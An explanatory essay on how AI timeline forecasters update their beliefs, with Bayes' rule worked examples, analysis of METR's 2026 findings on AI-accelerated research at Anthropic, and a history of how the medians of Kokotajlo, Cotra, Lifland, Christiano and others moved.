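A hypothetical forecaster, A, starts from the steady economic growth of the last century and so expects transformative AI to be far off. A gives it a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, a 20% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2060, and a 75% chance of arriving later or never. Then a new AI system does something A thought was still years away. Compared with the case where transformative AI arrives after 2060 or never, A judges such a surprise to be four times as likely if it arrives by 2035 and twice as likely if it arrives between 2036 and 2060.

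Bayes' rule works the same way with three possibilities as with two. A multiplies 5, 20 and 75 by 4, 2 and 1 to get 20, 40 and 75, then divides each by their total, 135, so that the chances again add up to 100%. The table also shows what happens if A keeps seeing equally strong evidence. The median dates are based on A spreading the probability evenly within each period.

| | By 2035 | 2036–2060 | After 2060 or never | Median |
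|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 5% | 20% | 75% | After 2060 or never |
| After one round | 15% | 30% | 56% | After 2060 or never |
| After two rounds | 34% | 34% | 32% | 2047 |
| After three rounds | 58% | 29% | 14% | 2034 |

The first round nearly triples A's probability of transformative AI by 2035 but leaves A's median unchanged. The second round is no stronger, but it moves the median to 2047.

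A can multiply by the full 4 : 2 : 1 each time only if each round is new evidence. If two companies release similar systems built with the same new training method in the same month, A has seen one advance and should count it about once.

### Why medians jump

Suppose a forecaster's median is 2060, and some news moves ten percentage points of probability from after 2060 to well before it. The chance of arrival by 2060 is now 60%, so the new median is the earlier year by which ten points fewer have built up. If each year around there has a 1% chance, that year is 2050. If each year has only a 0.3% chance, the median moves by about 33 years, to 2027. As a rough rule:

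shift in median ≈ probability moved across the median ÷ yearly probability near the median

A forecaster's median moves only when probability shifts from one side of it to the other. If a forecaster with a median of 2060 moves ten percentage points of probability from 2045 to 2030, the median doesn't change, even though they have changed their mind about something important. The rule also becomes inaccurate when the yearly probability changes a lot over the years in question.

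Real forecasts are lopsided enough for this to matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) each gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the arrival of the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The last two columns below show the results of applying the rule to their figures, assuming the probability is spread evenly between percentiles.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Ten points earlier moves the median | Ten points later moves the median |
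|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2.5 months | 7 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 8 months | 10 years |

The figures in the last column are too high, because arrival is usually more likely in the years just after a median than in years decades later. Still, disappointing news about AI would move all three medians further than encouraging news of the same size. So a shift of several years in Lifland's median could reflect a smaller change of mind than a shift of several months in Kokotajlo's. The probabilities someone gives to arrival by each of a few fixed years are a better record of how much they have updated.

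### What a forecaster should expect to believe later

A forecaster's average expected future probability should equal their present one. To check this for A, suppose the surprising result had an 80% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2035, 40% if it is coming in 2036–2060, and 20% otherwise, which is the same 4 : 2 : 1. Beforehand, A should have given the result a chance of

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 27%

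If the event happens, A's probability for 2035 rises from 5% to 14.8%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 1.4%. Weighted by how likely A thought each outcome was, the two probabilities average 5% (0.27 × 14.8% + 0.73 × 1.4%). If the average were above 5%, A would already have had a reason to give 2035 a higher probability.

A could still predict the probable direction of the change, because A had a 73% chance of becoming slightly more doubtful and a 27% chance of becoming much less doubtful.

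*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applied the principle to the fear that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried each time a company released a better model. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But someone who can already predict that the next model will be better, and that seeing it will worry them more, should be more worried now.

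The principle also limits how far anyone can expect to move. Carlsmith's rule is that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 1% who thought they had a 60% chance of reaching 2% would expect their future probability to average at least 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%, which is more than 1%. In the example, A rose nearly sevenfold, from 5% to 34%, so A should have given that rise at most about a one-in-seven chance. On A's own numbers, the chance of two such surprises in a row was about 9%.

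People should generally expect evidence to move them toward the truth. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should therefore expect to become less worried over time, and Carlsmith treats repeated updates toward more worry as a warning sign. He makes an exception for a danger that depends on something likely but not certain, such as somebody building AGI by a given date. In that case, a person can reasonably expect to become more worried when AGI arrives, and less worried only after it turns out to be safe.

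Davidson predicted that his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if five more years passed without AGI. This breaks no rule either, because his prior also implied a chance of about 3.6% that AGI would arrive in those years, which would have raised the estimate to 100%.

None of this applies directly to medians. Under Davidson's prior, for example, the median predictably moves later for as long as AGI doesn't arrive. Several moves in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of a mistake when the forecast is a median than when it is a probability for a fixed date.

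Carlsmith also describes updating on something he already knew. After researchers published a paper in April 2023 in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, he felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. Months earlier, a friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations. He had agreed in the abstract, but the idea hadn't felt real. He suggests picturing the evidence you expect and reacting to it early. But he thinks someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should "just say 'oops'" rather than stick to the old number for the sake of consistency.

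### Do people update too little or too much?

Ward Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, found that people revise their beliefs too little when they see new evidence. In his standard experiment, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone draws twelve chips from one of the bags, chosen at random, putting each back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people say there is a 70–80% chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag. The right answer is 97%, because each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3, and 7/3 to the fourth power is about 30. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as they should after one.

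Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found the opposite error in a tournament where people forecast world events. Their test uses only a record of someone's probabilities. If someone gives an event probability p, then p × (1 − p) measures their uncertainty, which is 0.16 at 20%. By the time the answer is known, the squares of all their changes in probability should add up, on average, to 0.16. Someone who swings from 20% to 60% and back, twice, has already reached 4 × 0.4², or 0.64, even though their forecast is back at 20%.

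It is hard to say which error is more common among AI forecasters. Edwards's subjects knew what was in each bag, but nobody knows how likely a given AI result would be if AGI were 20 years away. Augenblick and Rabin's test averages over many resolved questions, so it can't be applied to AGI alone, which is a single unresolved question.

### Good news can be bad news

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, produces much of the evidence that forecasters now react to. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

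The horizon has been doubling in less and less time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The horizon of public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks.

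How far such a figure should move a forecaster depends on what they expected. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with horizons reaching eight hours by August. Progress was about 50% faster than usual, but well short of that pace. For someone who had taken those arguments seriously, a year of unusually fast progress was still evidence against the earliest dates.

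The figure of 3.6 months was also not entirely new in November 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data from early in the year, had already found that horizons were growing tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who expected that rate to last should hardly have moved their median in November. But the analysis forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computation for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For a forecaster who agreed, another ten months of growth at the same rate was mild evidence for earlier dates.

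### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's other November 2026 result surprised far more people. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and going through internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

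Both numbers are uncertain. The central estimate was that the new pace was 1.9 times the old pace, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

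Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be a very large effect. (She now works at METR but took no part in the study.) Models improve because companies use more computation for training and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of improvement. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast.

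Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of the work, so doubling or tripling the rate requires four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra ends up with a requirement of about ten times as much work, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

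Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers suddenly produce ideas much faster has a strong reason to buy more computation to test them. This experimental computation is separate from the training computation that METR had ruled out as the cause. After allowing for it, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He reasons from what Anthropic would have wanted to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did, but METR's 80% is also a guess.

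The same evidence can bear strongly on one question and weakly on another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly toward earlier dates for the full automation of AI research, because AI was better at research, and improving faster, than he had realized. He moved only moderately toward expecting a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from helping much. But the shortage could still become serious a little later, which Davidson had always found more plausible.

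### Were the updates overdue?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was impatient with people who changed their forecasts because of METR. He pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying the same things about their own research for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with its model Opus 5.5. He thought a big update was probably wise but meant the forecaster had made a mistake before.

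METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives him some support. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. But METR used private data that outside forecasters didn't have in July.

A forecaster can also reasonably react weakly to a company's claim and strongly to an outside check on it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up research at an AI company, and the company then announces that it is. The company has an interest in seeming to be ahead, so the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That raises the probability to 27%. If an independent team with access to the data then reports the same thing, and its report is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it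 is false, the probability rises to 69%.

Mowshowitz's complaint applies to anyone who would have bet in October on METR finding what it found, because they should already have moved their medians. It applies less well to Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

By the following week, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) was also worried that some people were now making the opposite error by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecasters put it.

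### Keeping the simulations that match

The AI Futures Project had to feed METR's finding into a detailed model. Updating a model is easy when the evidence concerns one of its inputs. For example, in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the excess of this speedup over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

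An Anthropic staff survey suggested a speed-up of 4. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure, partly because a METR experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its own estimate was too low. A starting speed of 4 moves the date to about September 2027. If the excess also doubles every 3.5 months, as the surveys implied after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date moves to about May 2027.

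METR's estimate was harder to use because the full AI Futures Model predicts the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.) They then looked for simulated futures with that speedup.

The model simulates many possible futures, and each run draws its own values for the uncertain inputs, such as how good AI is at choosing which experiments to do. Only the runs in which the AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 was about 1.7 were kept. This is a crude form of Bayes' rule, in which a run has a likelihood of 1 if it matches the evidence and 0 if it doesn't. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027, only three months later.

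The date is so early because, in the typical matching run, AI is already as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026, and further automation then keeps speeding up the research. A simpler extrapolation that leaves out this further automation gives July or September 2027.

Keeping only runs that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November moved the SAR forecast later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the runs selected on the November figure alone had risen faster still.

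### When the model is surprised

Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%, or fewer than 40 runs in 1,000. The filtered date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs, where the model's developers had the least reason to check whether the simulated futures made sense.

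An observation that improbable is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident that the model was basically sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Multiplying these out gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for a sound model and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040 for an unsound one, so their confidence in the model should fall from 80% to 44%. Filtering omits this step because it only reweights runs within the model, without testing whether the true future is among them.

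The measurement could be wrong too. Suppose a forecaster thought the true speed-up was 1.2, 1.4 or 1.7, with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%, and that METR's chance of reporting about 1.7 was 10%, 25% or 50% respectively. After such a report, the probability of a true speed-up of 1.7 would be only 13%. A forecaster who uses the filter treats 1.7 as a fact, which requires trusting METR's estimate far more than the model's prediction while still trusting the model for the date of SAR.

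In August the forecasters had felt somewhat more confident than before, partly because three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar answers. These used time horizons, the speed-up of coders and AI companies' revenue. But all three fed into the same model of what happens to research as AI improves, so their agreement did not protect against a mistake in that model.

Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong. They looked for the reason in both its inputs and its structure, but call that analysis highly preliminary. They didn't adopt February 2027 as their forecast, and said only that SAR would likely arrive sometime in 2027. Their simpler methods, which skip most of the model, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Those dates are less likely to be affected by the model's errors, but they still rely heavily on data from Anthropic, including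 its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

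## How have forecasters' medians moved?

Most well-known AI forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner than they did in 2020, but few moved their forecasts steadily earlier. Several moved to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. Some also changed what they were forecasting, so comparing dates alone can overstate or understate how much they changed their minds.

The table lists forecasts by seven people and by Sentinel, a forecasting group. A date without a percentage is a median unless the entry says otherwise.

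| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 1998 | Next jump in growth | Within about 50 years, or within a century or so |
| Hanson | 2008 | Computer emulations of brains | Within two to six decades |
| Christiano | 2017 | Economy doubling every few years | Within 20 to 80 years |
| Christiano | 2023 | Singularity | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, with no slowdown | About one in three within a year |
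| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI | More than 10% by 2036 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | More than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 (15% by 2036) |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2040 (35% by 2036) |
| Cotra | 2025 | AI research sped up tenfold | About 2031 or 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2018, then early 2020 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2070, then about 2050 |
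| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025, then January 2026 | TED-AI | 2028, then December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2021, then July 2022 | Transformative AI | 2060, then 2050 |
| Lifland | April 2025, then January 2026 | TED-AI | 2031, then January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | Start of 2026, April, August | Automated Coder | Late 2029, mid-2028, November 2027 |
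| Lifland | Start of 2026, April, August | Automated Coder | Early 2032, mid-2030, January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR, with no slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Sentinel | Earlier, then November 2026 | Superhuman AI | 2031, then about 2028 |

### Those who started from growth or base rates

Hanson based his dates on the spacing of past jumps in economic growth, and they barely moved between 1998 and 2008. The latest jump in his series is the industrial revolution, so new AI systems can affect his estimate only after AI has changed the growth of the whole economy. His doubts about AI itself came instead from comparing the current boom with earlier ones that failed.

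Christiano also started from economic growth. The doublings he counted in 2017 suggested that the economy would be doubling every few years by some time between 2037 and 2097. By 2023 he was giving probabilities for a singularity, with a median after 2040. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). His main reason was that AI is doing a growing share of AI development.

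That is a big move. Spread evenly, Christiano's 15% chance between 2023 and 2030 is about 2% a year, and going from 2% to one in three takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25. The comparison is rough, because the new figure assumes no slowdown and he may always have thought the end of the decade more likely than the beginning. But even if he had put the whole 15% on this one year, his probability would have more than doubled. His picture of what happens has changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

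Karnofsky relied on other people's work, mainly biological anchors, Davidson's prior and surveys of experts, to forecast when AI would be able to automate the work of advancing science and technology. He noted that the reports' forecasts were for AI at least that capable, so their probabilities should, if anything, be too low for his purposes. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* mostly agrees.

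His probability for 2036 was "more than 10%" in both 2016 and 2021. If the chance is the same every year, a 10% probability over twenty years falls to 7.6% after five years without the event, so repeating the number in 2021 implied a slight shift toward earlier dates. But "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could have moved more in either direction.

### Cotra lowers the bar

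In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She calculated that the rise in her probability of transformative AI by 2036, from 15% to 35%, amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 3.

The first reason Cotra listed was that, by 2022, she thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough for AI to be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Cotra also thought that an AI could learn to do this research from short tasks with quick feedback, which favoured her anchors that required less computing power to train.

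Other reasons were corrections. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which amounts to only about two and a half years of growth at roughly the rates she had assumed. AI had also beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. And she now allowed for AI helping with AI research before it was transformative, as Davidson's later version of the model did.

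Small changes in her numbers probably mean little. She said that in 2020 she would have given noticeably different answers on different days. Her 2022 forecast also rose unevenly, giving transformative AI a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, which several readers found hard to justify.

By 2025 she gave a 25% chance that AI would speed up AI research tenfold by about 2028, with a median of about 2031 or 2032. A reader calculated that these probabilities were about five times what her 2020 model gave for the same years. That ratio is only a rough measure of how far she moved. The old model estimated when somebody could afford the training run, and actually building the AI would take longer, so the ratio understates her shift. But her new milestone is also easier to reach, which would raise the probability even if her views hadn't changed.

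In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too low. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the longest measured horizon from about five hours to about twelve, though the measurement was very noisy, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours on harder tasks, so her January forecast was too low, but perhaps not by as much as it seemed in March.

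Cotra has since become more careful about definitions. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), she warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its exact definition can double or triple the median wait. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, she wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That estimate is conditional and shouldn't be read as her new median.

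### Kokotajlo and Lifland before 2025

The most detailed record is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which reconstructs the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland from old posts and comments. Its earliest entries are guesses. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. In early 2020 he raised this to 40%. The project infers medians of "maybe" 2070 and 2050 from these forecasts, so it bases the first twenty-year shift in his median on a change of ten percentage points.

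The next twenty years of the shift came within a few months. In November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out, would come by 2030. That point could come before AGI, so part of the shift may be due to the change of milestone. But Cotra had published her draft that September, and he remembers getting about 2030 when he put his own inputs into her spreadsheet. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2029. It fell to 2027 in December 2022, when he was at OpenAI, and stayed there for two years.

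Lifland's median started about three decades later. In 2021 he roughly shared Karnofsky's forecast, and he generally assumed that people who work on AI lean toward early dates. In July 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, one of competition mathematics and one of academic knowledge.

By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks GPT-4 had something to do with it. By the middle of that year it was 2035, at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AI sooner. By December it was 2032, because of an early version of the project's own model and surprisingly good AI scores on a test of research engineering.

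### The later dates of 2025

In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been estimating when AI would reach top scores on the research-engineering test, then adding time for the skills the test leaves out. Kokotajlo found this method convincing, but he suspected he was open to it only because the gains from training larger models had recently slowed.

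When the *AI 2027* scenario came out in April, its date was already earlier than its lead author's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still his single most likely year, and that changing the date would have been annoying. A median can easily be later than the most likely year, because a long tail of late dates raises the median.

Forecasters moved their medians later again in 2025. In July, Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 because of errors in the project's model and an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 was possible, but by August it hadn't happened. After a conversation with him, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029.

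The AI Futures Project then built a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference arose because the project expected AI to help less in the years before full automation. Lifland's own date moved by only about two years, from 2030 (for a slightly harder milestone) to early 2032, because he hadn't fully trusted the old model.

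Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030. Several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat from a prediction of doom in 2027, but the AI Futures Project complained that they had compared his old most likely year with new medians, and had mistaken results based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts of roughly the same milestone. Over 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their forecasts later. Only Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours moved his earlier.

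### The return to 2027

Between January and April 2026, everyone in that comparison who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their dates for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project put this down mainly to METR's time horizons, whose doubling time Kokotajlo now estimated at four months instead of five and a half. Sales of coding agents had also grown very fast. Anthropic's agent was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

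But part of Kokotajlo's move came from requiring less of AI. He had thought that, before a company could do without human coders, AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the three years to one. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or roughly six months at four months per doubling. On that simple calculation, the lower requirement accounts for about a third of his move.

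The August changes were smaller, and each forecaster adjusted the model's output by judgment. Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were unfolding at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so Kokotajlo made his forecast a month earlier than the model's. Lifland made his later to allow for unknown mistakes, because a similar adjustment in 2025 had turned out well. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

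Until November, Kokotajlo gave SAR even odds of arriving before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR's findings at Anthropic then persuaded him and his co-authors that it would probably arrive in 2027. He gave the same year for AGI from 2022 to early 2025, but SAR is an easier milestone.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in the same month that Sentinel now expected superhuman AI about three years sooner than it had before. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn holds it back at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

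The route Patel expects has changed. AI research has many goals that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so AI could become excellent at research while still being bad at most jobs. He thinks it could then make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and become as general as people. One critic objected that most of the work is finding measures that AI can't game. Patel replied that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

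One person, Tadepalli, moved the other way in November. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and had shown that they made sense if AI made each researcher seven times faster. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he worked out that this speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The question compared the latest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so 1.3 excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided, but it is still far below seven. Tadepalli also thought people's updates were suspiciously one-sided. Google DeepMind had just caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, apparently without the same help from AI, and he counted that as evidence against a runaway lead.

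### Did everyone move the same way?

Nearly every forecaster with a dated record moved their median earlier over the whole period, but the direction of change depends on the end date chosen. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's median was later than it had been in 2021. The moves in 2025 are also evidence against the idea that these forecasters react to news in only one direction.

The probability that transformative AI arrives by a fixed year is a better test of bias than the median, and the few such probabilities on record from before 2023 mostly rose. Cotra and Lifland both raised theirs for arrival by 2036, Lifland from a little over 10% to about 20%, and Kokotajlo raised his for arrival by 2040. All three were watching the same few AI systems, so their increases are closer to one piece of evidence that forecasters started too low than to three independent ones.

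Forecasters who started with later medians did move them further. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median was about eight years away and Lifland's was about 39. By January 2026, they were five and nine years away. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because a median of 2029 could not move 25 years earlier. But Lifland's remaining time also shrank more in proportion, by a factor of more than four, compared with less than two for Kokotajlo's.

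This convergence is weaker evidence for the early dates than agreement among independent forecasters would be, because these forecasters have influenced one another. Lifland attributes some of his moves to the people he spent time with, and possibly to Cotra's 2022 revision. That revision drew on conversations with Christiano and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo credits Lifland and Greenblatt for two of his moves to later dates.

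Much of the movement also came from changes of method. Lifland at first borrowed Karnofsky's forecast and distrusted enthusiasts, but later built models of AI research. Christiano went from counting doublings of the economy to asking how soon AI could automate its own development. Cotra and Patel both moved their forecasts earlier after deciding that AI could become good at AI research before it became good at everything else. METR's findings would have mattered much less to a forecaster still working from growth rates.

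### Who gets counted?

A list of well-known forecasters leaves out most people with an opinion, because only those who care enough about AI dates to publish them more than once have a record. Someone who started with 2060 and saw no reason to change probably didn't join a project that issues quarterly updates, so the records make people who began with late dates look more persuadable than they are. The records also rely partly on forecasters' own memories, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* had to guess at some of its ranges and group together rather different definitions of AGI.

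The direction of the moves is probably real. Samotsvety's forecasters had also moved to earlier dates by 2023, and the Metaculus community also moved to later dates in 2025. The size of the moves is much less certain. Some prominent people still give late dates. For example, the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

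In 2022, Cotra noticed the influence of the people around her. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late. Hardly anyone had said they were too early, though she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have.

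## Why can two people update in the same direction and still disagree?

Forecaster A started from the steady growth of the last century and went from a 5% to a 58% chance of transformative AI by 2035 over three rounds of evidence. Forecaster B starts from hyperbolic growth and so finds early dates much more plausible. B initially gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, a 45% chance between 2036 and 2060, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. B sees the same evidence as A and interprets it the same way, so B also multiplies the three chances by 4, 2 and 1 in each round.

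| | A: by 2035 | B: by 2035 | Gap in points | A's median | B's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 5% | 20% | 15 | After 2060 or never | 2052 |
| After one round | 15% | 39% | 24 | After 2060 or never | 2042 |
| After two rounds | 34% | 60% | 26 | 2047 | 2034 |
| After three rounds | 58% | 76% | 19 | 2034 | 2032 |

The evidence seems to drive A and B apart for two rounds and then bring them back together. But their odds show that one part of the disagreement never changes. At the start, A's odds of "by 2035" against "after 2060 or never" are 5 to 75, and B's are 20 to 35, which is 8.6 times as high. Each round multiplies both by 4. After three rounds A's odds are about 4.3 to 1 and B's are about 37 to 1, which is still 8.6 times as high. The likelihood ratio cancels:

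(B's prior odds × likelihood ratio) / (A's prior odds × likelihood ratio) = B's prior odds / A's prior odds

The same evidence moves a probability by more percentage points in the middle of the scale than at the ends. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 raises a probability of 1% to about 4%, 50% to 80%, and 99% to 99.7%. As such evidence accumulates, the gap between two people's forecasts widens while the higher one crosses the middle and the lower one is still near the bottom. It narrows once the lower one crosses the middle and the higher one is near the top.

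The rule applies to any pair of periods, but not to "by 2035" against everything else. On that comparison, B's odds start at 4.75 times A's and end at 2.4 times. The ratio falls because the evidence counts more heavily against "after 2060 or never" than against 2036–2060. A initially puts most of the remaining probability on "after 2060 or never", while B puts most of it on 2036–2060.

Each round of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so the constant 8.6 equals about a round and a half. If one round arrives every year, A will reach roughly B's current odds in about 18 months. A has responded to every piece of evidence exactly as strongly as B has, though B may feel that A keeps being proved wrong.

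### One story, three forecasters

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil spent three hours trying to work out why they disagreed. Their written dialogue, *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023), began with the question of when AI could do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo then made up a story of very fast progress and asked the others what probability they would give "AGI by 2027" at each stage. The last two columns compare his answers with Erdil's.

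| Stage of the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 6% | 44 | 16 |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% | 44 | 16 |
| 2. It becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% | 53 | 14 |
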